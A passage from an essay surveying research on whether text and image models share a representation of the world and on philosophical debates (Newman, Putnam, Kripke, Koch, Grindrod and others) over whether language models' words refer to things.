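In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that knowing only this structure would tell us nothing about the world except how many things it contains. If any relation counts, a collection of things has every structure that its size allows. For example, we can define a "distance" that puts a teapot 1 unit from the number seven, seven 2 units from the city of Cardiff, and the teapot 2.5 units from Cardiff. The traveller's three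 words then fit these three things exactly as well as they fit the animals.

Hilary Putnam later turned this into an argument about reference. Suppose we reinterpret English by swapping Rex the dog with a teapot. "Rex" now refers to the teapot, and "barks" applies to the teapot and everything that barks except Rex. "Rex barks" is still true. If we adjust every other word in the same way, every English sentence keeps its truth value. So the messages about coconuts always have a rival interpretation, provided that it changes enough other words too. More text can't rule it out, because it makes all the same sentences true.

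The usual reply is that only some relations count. David Lewis argued in 1984 that some groupings are more natural than others because their members really resemble one another, and that a correct interpretation assigns words to natural groupings as far as possible. A grouping of all dogs except one, plus a teapot, is therefore a poor candidate for the meaning of "dog". Others appeal to causes, since dogs, unlike the teapot, have a lot to do with why people say "dog".

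Putnam answered that "natural" and "cause" are just more words, so we can swap what they refer to as well. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to fit the actual causes or resemblances, whatever anyone says about them, so the restriction isn't just another sentence to interpret. That seems right, but it means the pattern fixes reference only together with something that determines which relations matter.

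In the experiments on matching words with pictures, researchers choose a measure of distance before they look for a match, so they can't invent one afterward to produce it. The picture vectors also come from photographs, and a photograph of a dog is partly caused by the dog. A successful match extends that causal connection to the words. Because the experiments rely on more than the pattern of relations, Newman's objection doesn't count against them, and they don't answer it.

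Syrota and colleagues raise a related technical problem. In many models, the internal space can be stretched or bent without changing what the model does, so the plain distance between two vectors partly reflects accidents of training. Their method instead measures how much the underlying data change along the path from one point to the other.

### Shadows on the wall

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as neural networks get larger and train on more data, their internal representations converge on a shared representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, text and photographs are different shadows of the same objects.

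*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huh and his co-authors tested this. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model. For each image they found the ten others with the closest vectors, did the same for its caption, and counted how many items appeared in both lists. This measure is called *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. Two unrelated models would share about 1 per cent (10 ÷ 1,023) of their neighbours. In Koepke and colleagues' version of the test, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA share 13.5 per cent. Huh and his co-authors found that better language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

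Another common measure, *centred kernel alignment* or CKA, uses the whole pattern. It lists the similarity of every pair of images according to one model and of every pair of captions according to the other. After centring the similarities, it takes the cosine between the two lists, as we did with the rows for "dog" and "cat". A score of 1 means the centred lists are proportional.

Both measures rely on people who know which caption belongs to which image. A high score means that the two patterns agree under the correct match, but some other match might fit just as well. With distances of 1, 1 and 2, the traveller's words and animals would get a perfect score even though a wrong match fits equally well. Testing whether the pattern alone picks out the correct match requires an experiment in which nobody supplies the pairs.

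### Matching words and pictures blind

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, started with ten kinds of thing, such as dogs and ships. They averaged a vision model's vectors over many photographs of each kind, and a language model's vectors over several phrases for it. They then measured the distances between the ten image vectors and between the ten word vectors, and looked for the match between the two sets, out of 10! (about 3.6 million), that distorted these distances least. With DINOv2 as the vision model, the best-fitting match was right for 80 per cent of the kinds in one collection of photographs and for all of them in another, compared with an average of 10 per cent for guessing.

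An outsider needs nine pairings to identify a ten-state lantern code, but here the distances were enough without any pairings. Words for animals and vehicles occur in contexts that depend on what those things are like. The lantern code has no comparable pattern, since for the code's purposes two lanterns are no more like three than like seven.

People still chose the ten kinds, made sure that each had exactly one word, and sorted the photographs by kind before averaging them. When a clustering program did the sorting instead, the best combination of models named 51 per cent of the photographs correctly. The fit also had to be very good. In a comparison of search methods, the best possible match was right about all ten kinds, while two standard methods that found worse fits got only 34 and 38 per cent right.

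For sets of more than ten kinds, Schnaus and his co-authors used the correct pairing to choose kinds whose words and pictures already had similar patterns. Accuracy was high for small sets chosen in this way and fell as the sets grew. So the pattern is enough for some larger sets, but finding them by this method requires already knowing the correct pairing. They also mention that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, can hardly be matched to a picture.

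Bender and Koller thought that a model trained on text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs could not count the jumping dogs in a picture. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) have since tried something fairly close to this in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*. They used photographs and captions from the same large collection, but left out the caption of every photograph they used. Their program sorts the photographs into 30 groups and the captions into another 30, then matches the groups by their pattern of similarities. It then alternates between pairing individual photographs with captions and rotating one set of vectors to bring the pairs closer together.

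They tested the alignment on new photographs by counting how many captions came out closer to each photograph than its own caption did. Across 21 combinations of models, an average of 15.4 per cent of captions were closer, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At that rate, the right caption would rank about 155th in a list of a thousand. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, would usually rank it first or second. The aligned models correctly classified 47 per cent of photographs from ten categories.

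Some of that inaccuracy came from the models and the search. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave the same photographs to seven vision models and the same captions to three language models. They pooled the vectors on each side and looked for a single match between the two pools. Again, no photograph had its own caption among the texts. An attempt failed if more than 5 per cent of captions ranked ahead of the right one. When they matched models two at a time, 68 of 105 attempts failed, and an average of 14.6 per cent of captions ranked ahead of the right one. With pooling, no attempts failed, and the average fell to about 1 per cent. The models evidently share more of the pattern than comparing any two of them reveals.

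So Bender and Koller seem to have been wrong that nothing in such data could link descriptions with pictures. But neither experiment tested whether a system could count jumping dogs, and the texts were unusually easy to match with pictures. They were all captions written to describe photographs, and in the main experiments the captions and photographs covered the same sorts of scene in much the same proportions. Schnaus and colleagues also got a rough match with captions from a different collection, but those captions described photographs too, and most writing doesn't.

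The method also needs the photographs. While the octopus stayed underwater, it would have nothing to match its words with. If it came to the surface with such a program, it might make a decent guess at which objects were the coconuts, without anyone pointing one out.

Matching is much more accurate when both models learned from text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a system called vec2vec that translates one text model's vectors into another's. It learns from two separate sets of a million passages, with no passage known to be in both. On questions and answers like those it had trained on, out of 8,192 candidates, the translated vector was closest to the correct one 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the models. Three of the models shared an underlying design, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation.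 On medical records, accuracy for one pair of models fell to 1 per cent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best run.

However accurate vec2vec is, it only connects text with text. Two octopuses listening to different cables could use it to translate between their representations, but it would not connect those representations to actual coconuts.

### How much do text and image models agree?

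Blind matching can't recover more than the two patterns share, and researchers spent much of 2026 arguing about how much they share. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity measures inflate the scores of large models. If two models each gave 1,024 items a list of 1,024 random numbers, their score on one such measure, CKA, would be about 0.5, even though the lists were unrelated. With lists of 8,192 numbers, it would be about 0.89. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so their best score is more likely to be high by chance.

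To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions 200 times, each time repeating the search for the best layers and recalculating the score. They set the new zero at the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceeded. If that score was 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 became (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 combinations of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. They say that the convergence "largely disappears", which is fair, although some correlation remains. Nearest-neighbour overlap hardly changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

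Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbourhoods agree in any detail. The ten nearest items out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1 per cent, and in such a small collection the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. In a larger one, the vision model's nearest match might be a car seen from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent of their neighbours. When they compared the nearest 1 per cent instead of the nearest ten, agreement between text and images held steady as the collection grew. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to a length of 100 to 250 words.

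Text and image models therefore share broad categories but organise the details differently. The shared categories may be enough for a word like "dog", because the task is to separate dogs from wolves and horses, but they would help less with "lurcher", which has to be distinguished from other kinds of dog.

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) makes a more sweeping criticism, arguing that text and images contain different information, so larger models won't close the gap between vision and text models. For example, a vision model gives two photographs of small birds on branches a similarity of −0.06, while their captions have a similarity of 0.97. Over a whole collection, the typical difference between a vision model's similarity scores and a text model's was 3.3 times that between two text models' scores.

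That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. By the same measure, the gap between DINOv3 and CLIP's image model was 10.9, though both process images, and the gap between an ordinary text model and CLIP's text model was 11.2. Two vision models were three times as far apart as vision and text, so the measure must reflect something besides the difference between text and images. Part of the gap may come from the range of scores each model tends to produce.

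Gideoni and colleagues also tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". They subtracted the vector for "king" from the one for "queen", added "man", and checked whether "woman" was among the ten closest of 746 concepts. For the vision models, they averaged the vectors of several photographs of each concept. All the text models succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time and all the vision models less than 45 per cent. Chance is about 1 per cent, so the vision models had learned many of the same relations. Some of the analogies they missed were not a fair test of a vision model, since many pair capital cities with countries, and it isn't obvious what a photograph of France should look like.

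They infer from the missing analogies that no linear map can translate between the two kinds of vector. That holds for exact maps and exact analogies, but neither text models nor vision models satisfy analogies exactly. And if each vector has 768 numbers, a common length, and the vectors for the 746 concepts are linearly independent, an exact linear map always exists, however different the two patterns are. Such a map would amount to a lookup table, so a more useful question is whether a map fitted on some concepts works for others.

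Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, re-examined the original claim that better language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues had found that this trend levelled off for recent models. Herbst and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that the trend depended on the captions. With careful human descriptions, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66. It was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions that Huh and colleagues had used, and 0.26 with short synthetic ones. The correlation was still 0.59 when they cut the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length wasn't the reason for the differences.

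On the better captions, text and image models shared just over 30 per cent of their neighbours, compared with about 50 per cent for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, so these figures also measure agreement about broad categories. They restore the evidence for the trend but don't address Koepke and colleagues' objection about details.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, proves a theorem about when such convergence should happen in models that learn by giving similar vectors to related views of the world, such as two frames of one video. Under ideal conditions, including text and images that lose no information, models of text and of images end up with the same pattern if both kinds of training treat the same states of the world as related. The paper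 also shows that predicting the next word resembles a flawed version of this training, which uses part of the model's vectors for peculiarities of text. No rotation can match these peculiarities with anything in an image, which may be one reason ordinary language models agree only partly with vision models.

Even ideal convergence might not make blind matching possible. Syrota and colleagues point out that the training methods that give models the same distances also tend to spread their vectors out evenly. An even spread, like the evenly covered sphere, looks the same after any rotation. Two models could therefore have exactly the same pattern, and we still couldn't tell from it which point in one corresponds to which point in the other.

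### Moving a word from one model to another

A match between two models' patterns doesn't show that either model uses its pattern. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether models do by moving words from one model into another. For each word, they calculated the direction in a language model's internal space that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They calculated the same kind of direction for each class in 19 image classifiers, which had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection, and had never received any text.

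They then looked for a rotation that would map the language model's directions onto the classifier's. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can match the two sets only to the extent that their patterns have the same shape. They fitted the rotation on more than 580 class names and tested it on 120 held-back classes. To test a class, they rotated the language model's direction for its name and added the result to the classifier's internal state while the classifier processed a photograph.

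Here are the average results for 437 combinations of models, in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the odds of the chosen class over the others by about 2.7.

| Source of the added direction | Language model to classifier | Classifier to language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation fitted on matched names | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Best linear map fitted on the same names | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| The receiving model's own direction | 13.5 | 15.7 |

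The rotation achieved 84 to 85 per cent as much as the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the pattern. Most of what a linear map can carry between these models is therefore shared shape. The rotation's effect on the classifiers was positive in both directions for all 437 combinations, but it fell to 0.06 nats when Murphy and Brostow shuffled the names before fitting the rotation.

The rotation, though, achieved only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. These percentages compare logarithms, so they understate the difference in odds. A push of 3.10 nats multiplies the odds by about 22, and one of 13.5 nats by about 730,000. Two-thirds of the transferred effect was also shared with closely related classes, so a push towards one breed of dog would largely be a push towards dogs in general. The part specific to the chosen class put it ahead of all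 its close relatives 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent by chance. This is the same coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found, but here it also affects what the models do.

The rotation depended on more than 580 pairs that people supplied, each matching a direction in the language model to a class in the classifier. The experiment is good evidence that once people have matched several hundred points in two patterns, the match extends to new points. It leaves open whether anyone could have found the rotation from the two patterns alone. The blind-matching results make that more plausible, but they come from a different kind of vector. DINOv2, the vision model that did best at matching ten kinds of thing, was among the models that didn't agree with language models in Murphy and Brostow's tests. It was trained on unlabeled photographs, whereas the classifiers that did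 agree were trained on categories that people chose.

Extending a pattern to new words can also fail when people do supply pairs. Gideoni and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model by training an adapter on captioned images, but removed every example that involved certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas. Each model had already learned these concepts separately. The combined system named them in photographs 21.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent when the training included them. For a much smaller system, the figures were 1.2 and 84 per cent. The larger system did better than the smaller one without those examples, but most of its ability to name the concepts still came from captioned images of them.

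The image classifiers were trained without text, but people's use of words still shaped them. People chose the thousand categories, which include particular breeds of dog, and sorted the training photographs into them. The classifiers received class numbers instead of names, but those numbers are records of how people used the names. So when a rotation maps "beagle" from a language model into a classifier, both representations depend partly on people who already called certain dogs beagles.

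## Do a model's words inherit their meaning from human speakers?

If a word's meaning is a convention, it belongs to the community, and newcomers acquire it along with the word. In a Welsh-speaking village, for example, "ceffyl" already refers to horses, so a child who moves there and picks up the word from the neighbours can immediately use it to say something false about a horse. A language model also takes its words from people who already meant something by them, so its words might refer to things even if the model can't tell what those things are.

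The argument depends on externalism, which the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s.

### Kripke's chains

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held, roughly, that a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it, so "Aristotle" might refer to whoever taught Alexander the Great. Kripke objected that people can refer to someone about whom they know nothing true. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a student called Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke texts the claim to a friend. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's information, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. But the message is false, because it is about Peano, who did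 not prove this.

In Kripke's alternative, somebody first fixes the reference of a name, by pointing or by giving a description, and other people then pass the name on. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk to other people, and the name spreads through a chain of speakers. Someone who overhears the name "Feynman" in a market can use it to refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to distinguish him from any other physicist. Kripke adds that whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

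### Putnam's other planet

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Even so, "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people on each planet had been calling "water". So an Earth speaker and her double on Twin Earth could have the same information and still refer to different things.

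Putnam's other well-known example is that many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when that person uses it. A few people can recognise beeches and everybody else relies on their judgement, an arrangement Putnam called the *division of linguistic labour*.

### Strings with a history

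Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models. Suppose ants crawling over sand happen to leave a trail that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail isn't a statement about Peano, but Luke's message is. Accurate information about Peano can't explain the difference, since Luke has none. Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is that Luke's use of the name has a history that leads back through other people to Peano himself. If everyone had always called the mathematician "Bianchi", Luke would have written "Bianchi", but the ants would have left the same trail.

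Suppose a model trains on the sentence Luke read and then produces it. A sceptic will object that the model received only form, which can't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that its inputs were "forms with particular histories of referential use". A word's history can determine what it refers to even if its user can't trace that history, as Luke couldn't with "Peano".

This answer avoids the problem raised by Bender and Koller's octopus. An externalist can accept that the octopus can't learn from the cable which fruit the islanders call "coconut" and still hold that the octopus's word refers to that fruit, just as "water" referred to the local liquid on each of the two planets. But this kind of reference isn't evidence that the octopus has learned anything about fruit.

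Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether its use of them connects to earlier uses in the right way. They don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer, but they end with an example meant to make this plausible. In it, Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is through text messages on a screen. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that when Izzy writes "Peano", he refers to Peano. But this may be because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so we readily assume that he also intends to use words as his correspondents do. A sceptic doubts that a model has any such intention.

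### Water and oxygen

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) that a word's history doesn't generally explain its reference, even for people. The liquid that people on Earth have called "water" contained H₂O and no XYZ, which explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. But all of that liquid also contained oxygen, so the history can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen.

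He compares this to paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis and two friends without syphilis don't, his untreated syphilis explains the difference, but it wouldn't explain why he has paresis and another untreated patient doesn't. The same problem arises for "dog", since every dog anyone has pointed at was also a mammal.

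Relying on experts doesn't remove the difficulty, because chemists say "water" in the presence of oxygen whenever they say it in the presence of H₂O. Counting only their uses for pure samples doesn't help either, because how pure a sample must be depends on its purpose. A chemist who asks for a warm water bath will accept water that would ruin a sensitive experiment with isotopes. Ostertag concludes that something besides history must help to fix reference.

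That seems right, but it concerns how English came to have a word for water. "Water" already referred to water, and not to oxygen, long before anyone built a language model. A newcomer needs only a suitable connection to the people who already use the word. The child in the Welsh village doesn't have to repeat whatever made "ceffyl" refer to horses and not to mammals in general.

Ostertag's other objection is a more serious threat to inheritance. On Kripke's account, a name keeps its reference as it passes from speaker to speaker because each person intends to preserve it. A model can be causally connected to text without having that intention. Ostertag accepts that models' outputs could refer if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to other people's usage, but he doubts that either is true.

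Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have the intention needed for its words to refer. They point out that this intention can't be very demanding, because young children refer to things without thinking about reference or speech communities. An implicit intention to use a word as others do would be enough.

### Training in place of an intention

Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) assumes that language models have no mental states and argues that their words can refer anyway. Koch takes the purpose of Kripke's condition to be excluding cases like the aardvark, in which someone takes a name and uses it for something else. People mostly use a name automatically once they have learned it, so it seems enough that they don't decide to change its reference. But when they first pick it up, something has to ensure that their use will continue the earlier one. An intention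 does this in people, and Koch thinks training does it in models, because developers build them to apply words as the training text does.

Koch extends the argument from names to words for kinds. Kripke imagined somebody introducing "gold" as the word for whatever substance makes up almost all of certain samples. Others could then pass the word on like a name. "Tiger" and "electron" can work in the same way, and Koch thinks the same is true of any word that people could introduce through examples, including "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball. That would also include "dog".

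Koch reaches much the same result with a rival version of the causal theory. The philosopher Gareth Evans noticed that a name's reference can change without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. Koch suggests that a model's counterpart to this information is its data about which words occur near the name. "Lemur" and "vanilla" often occur near "Madagascar" because of what lives and grows on the island, so the island is the main source of the model's information too.

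The aardvark case can occur with a language model, although Koch says that the way models are built rules it out. A user can tell a chatbot, "I have an aardvark called Napoleon. What should he eat?" The chatbot will probably recommend insects for Napoleon, and it won't be talking about the emperor. This doesn't refute Koch's account, since the chatbot has joined the user's chain, and Koch allows that a model can pick up a name from a conversation. But it means that training alone doesn't determine which chain a particular use of "Napoleon" belongs to.

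People can settle which Napoleon they are referring to by intending one or the other. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model's internal vectors and the surrounding text can settle such questions for a model. In "Kim won't eat the kiwi", for example, the vector for "kiwi" tends to fall in one region when the word means the fruit and in another when it means the bird. Sometimes neither the vectors nor the context will favour one reading, and then there may be no fact about which is correct. Human speech can be ambiguous in the same way.

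Some people don't accept that training can replace an intention. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, for example, argues that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions.

### A sentence in Swahili

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Green agrees with Koch's conclusion but not his argument. Koch wrote that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Green objects that models represent words as points in a vector space, which doesn't seem to be how people learn them. A text-only model also can't see that a beach ball is red, and it may be unable to apologise or give a warning.

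In his reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch explains that he meant only that models continue the same practice, by whatever mechanism. A person who for some reason couldn't apologise could still refer to Napoleon. Koch has the stronger argument. Someone blind from birth can also say that a beach ball is red, and the statement will be true or false depending on the ball's colour.

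Green prefers an argument based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a *phatic act*, roughly the act of uttering words as words of a particular language with a particular grammar. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, while treating "mbwa" as a noun and "anabweka" as a verb. The sentence means that the dog barks, so if the dog does bark, Green has still said something true. If dust settled on a worktop in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words. Green thinks that language models are sensitive enough to grammar to perform phatic acts, and that their sentences therefore have the usual meaning. The argument would apply to words like "every" and "not", which nobody could have introduced by pointing at something.

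Koch answers that Austin's act does require an intention, since a person whose cough happens to sound exactly like "go" hasn't uttered an English word. He also argues that skill in grammar is too general to connect a name with its bearer. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone somewhere happens to have that name, he hasn't referred to that person, even though he knows plenty of grammar.

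The made-up name shows that grammar isn't enough, but Green can easily add that the speaker must have got the word from people who use it. Green did get "mbwa" from Swahili speakers, however indirectly. His account then depends on history and comes close to Koch's. Koch's point about intentions is harder to reconcile with his own argument. If training can replace the intention to preserve a name's reference, it is unclear why training can't also replace the intention to produce a sentence of English. A cough isn't part of anyone's practice of speaking English, whereas a model writes "go" because English speakers do.

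Green also identifies a mistake in the criticism of language models as "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and three colleagues made in 2021. They chose the name partly because no communicative intent lies behind a model's text. That lack of intent may show that the text has no speaker meaning, but it doesn't show that the text has no conventional meaning. "Mbwa anabweka" has a conventional meaning even though Green doesn't know Swahili.

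### Do words refer, or do people?

Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy reject the externalism that Mandelkern and Linzen rely on. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, they defend *internalism*, which explains meaning in terms of the minds of individual language users. On this view, a word is more like an instruction to the brain systems that plan, reason and remember than a label attached to a thing. People can communicate because their private versions of a language overlap, not because they share words tied to things in the world. Baggio and Murphy agree with the philosopher P. F. Strawson that it is people who refer to things, not words. They conclude that neither a model nor its words can refer, because models lack the mental structures that allow people to do so.

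Some of their objections concern how many kinds of words externalism covers. It suits names and words for natural kinds, but it is hard to say what the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to. "Here" refers to a different place whenever the speaker moves, but a language model has no obvious location. It is also unclear who "us" includes when a chatbot writes it.

These limits apply to Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, which traces words back to things, but they are less of a problem for the more general idea that meaning belongs to a community. English speakers have conventions for using "democracy" even if no object corresponds to it, and a newcomer can adopt those conventions too. A model can also inherit the standing meaning of "here", roughly the place where the speaker is, but the word refers to a place only if the speaker has a location.

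Baggio and Murphy ask whether it would matter philosophically if a model had trained only on ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences and still became as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think the answer is obvious, presumably no. But an externalist can agree, because the ants had no connection to Peano. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks the shapes of the letters are enough to give words meaning.

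They also recognise that denying that models can refer to things creates a problem. If "Peano" refers to nobody in a chatbot's biography of Peano, we can't say that "Peano taught in Bologna" is false, except under some reader's interpretation. They suggest solving this by saying that a model's text is *about* whatever the same claims would be about if a human had made them. A computer-written summary of physics papers would then be about electrons, even though the computer can't refer to them.

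This grants most of what the inheritance argument assumes. What a human's claim would be about depends on what the words mean in English, so what the model's sentence is about depends on that too. Mandelkern and Linzen asked only about the words and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. The remaining disagreement is partly over whether to call the relation between the words and what they are about "reference". Internalists also explain that relation differently, but their explanation has to apply to Luke's message too.

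### Did the designers supply the reference?

The philosopher Samuel Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because of what its designers intended. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025), he denies that training connects a model to Kripke's chains. He thinks the training text supplies only data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books, where what the philosophers meant doesn't affect the count.

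For Wheeler, what matters is that the designers built the system to give true answers. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees can be right or wrong about the temperature, although it has no intentions. He also imagines sharing an email account with his son, who is called Samuel too. When a bank's computer sends an automatic message to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, even if nobody at the bank was thinking of either.

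The comparison with counting is misleading because a model, unlike a person who only counts the word "and", goes on to use the words, putting "Peano" into new sentences where people might have put it. The email seems to support Koch better than Wheeler. "Samuel" refers to the father because he once typed his name into a form and the bank's computer passed it on, so a machine is one link in the chain between the name and him.

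The designers' intentions are also too general to explain reference by themselves. An engineer who has never heard of Peano can build a model that writes about him. She may intend the model to use names correctly, but what counts as correct for "Peano" depends on how other people have used it. Her intention may help to explain why the model's use counts as continuing theirs, which Koch explains by training, but a full explanation still needs the speakers who connected the name to Peano.

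Wheeler also suggests that ChatGPT treats names more or less as very detailed descriptions. If those descriptions determined what the names refer to, Kripke's objection would apply again. A model that had learned only Luke's sentence would refer to Gödel when it wrote "Peano", and its false statement would count as true.

### Consumers and copies

Koch's critics focus on intentions, which belong to the theory of minds. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that they should use a theory of linguistic content instead, because people want to know whether a chatbot's text is meaningful. Such a theory explains how somebody's use of a word comes to be meaningful in a language. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, apply a theory of mental content, which explains how an internal state comes to be about something.

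Grice explained what words mean by what speakers intend, so his work might seem to make intentions necessary for meaning. Grindrod borrows a reply from the philosopher Emma Borg, that even if people needed intentions to establish linguistic conventions, it doesn't follow that everyone who uses an established convention must have the right intention each time.

Grindrod applies two theories. The first comes from Evans's later work, in which every name has a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. *Producers* have dealt with the thing directly and can add to the information. *Consumers* use the name with the information they have received. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can all use it to refer to him. Grindrod thinks that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Its answers show that it has stored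 much of the relevant information, and researchers have had some success getting even small models such as GPT-2 to sort names into people, places and organisations.

On this view, models depend on people who have encountered the things they write about, as sceptics have always said, but the models' words are still meaningful. But Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops that requirement, so critics who think such an intention is essential won't be persuaded.

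The second theory, by Ruth Millikan, gives intentions a much smaller role. For Millikan, each use of a word is a copy of earlier uses, and people keep copying the word because it has been useful to both speakers and hearers. The function of an ordinary statement is to give the hearer a true belief, because this is largely why people keep making statements. A copy gets its function from the earlier uses it descends from, as a heart gets its function from the hearts of its owner's ancestors. So if a chatbot writes "Most dogs live forty years", the sentence has failed at its function, whether or not the chatbot intended anything.

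This requires a way to tell real copies from accidental lookalikes. Grindrod's test is whether a word's function helps explain why the word has appeared again. The function doesn't explain the ants' trail, but it helps explain a language model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons people had for choosing one word over another. Grindrod thinks a much simpler program, which chooses each word based only on the previous one, probably fails the test.

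That seems to be a difference of degree. If "dogs bark" is ninety times as common as "dogs meow" in the simple program's text, the program will usually write "bark" after "dogs", partly because people have used these words to say true things about dogs. Its words may therefore be real copies too, even if most of its sentences are nonsense. This isn't absurd, since words also keep their meaning when a photocopier reproduces them. But it suggests that a machine needs very little to inherit a word's meaning.

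### True in English

If a model's words inherit their meaning from human speakers, a chatbot's sentences can be true or false in English. "Most dogs live forty years" is false whoever reads it, and a reader who takes "dogs" to refer to parrots has misread it. The meaning still comes from other people, as it does for "Peano" in Luke's message. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* that even a sentence nobody has written before can inherit its meaning this way, although they think new names coined by a model are harder to explain.

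None of this shows that the model understands what it writes. Suppose a child too young to read arranges word magnets on a fridge to read "the dog ate Peano". The words are English because the manufacturer copied them from English speakers, and they form a sentence with an ordinary meaning, but the child doesn't understand it.

Green's Swahili is a closer comparison, because Green would at least be treating the words as a sentence. Unlike a Swahili speaker, he couldn't check whether the sentence was true by listening for the dog, or infer from it that an animal was making a noise. A text-only model can't listen for the dog either, but it can learn to make the inference. If Kripke is right about how words pass from one user to another, "mbwa" would refer to dogs in the model's sentences even if the model couldn't make that inference.

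## Can a machine take part in a convention?

Green could say something true in Swahili without understanding it, because Swahili speakers had already given the words a meaning. But a speaker may still have to use the words as Swahili for them to have that meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a language model uses its words as words of any language. They accept that convention gives English words their standing meanings, but argue that convention leaves several readings open, that a speaker's intentions must determine which one applies, and that models have no such intentions.

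### Which bat?

Suppose Sita glimpses a shape in the window, takes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone around her can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. English allows "bat" to mean either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention decided what "bat" meant, even though her hearers had good reason to take it the other way.

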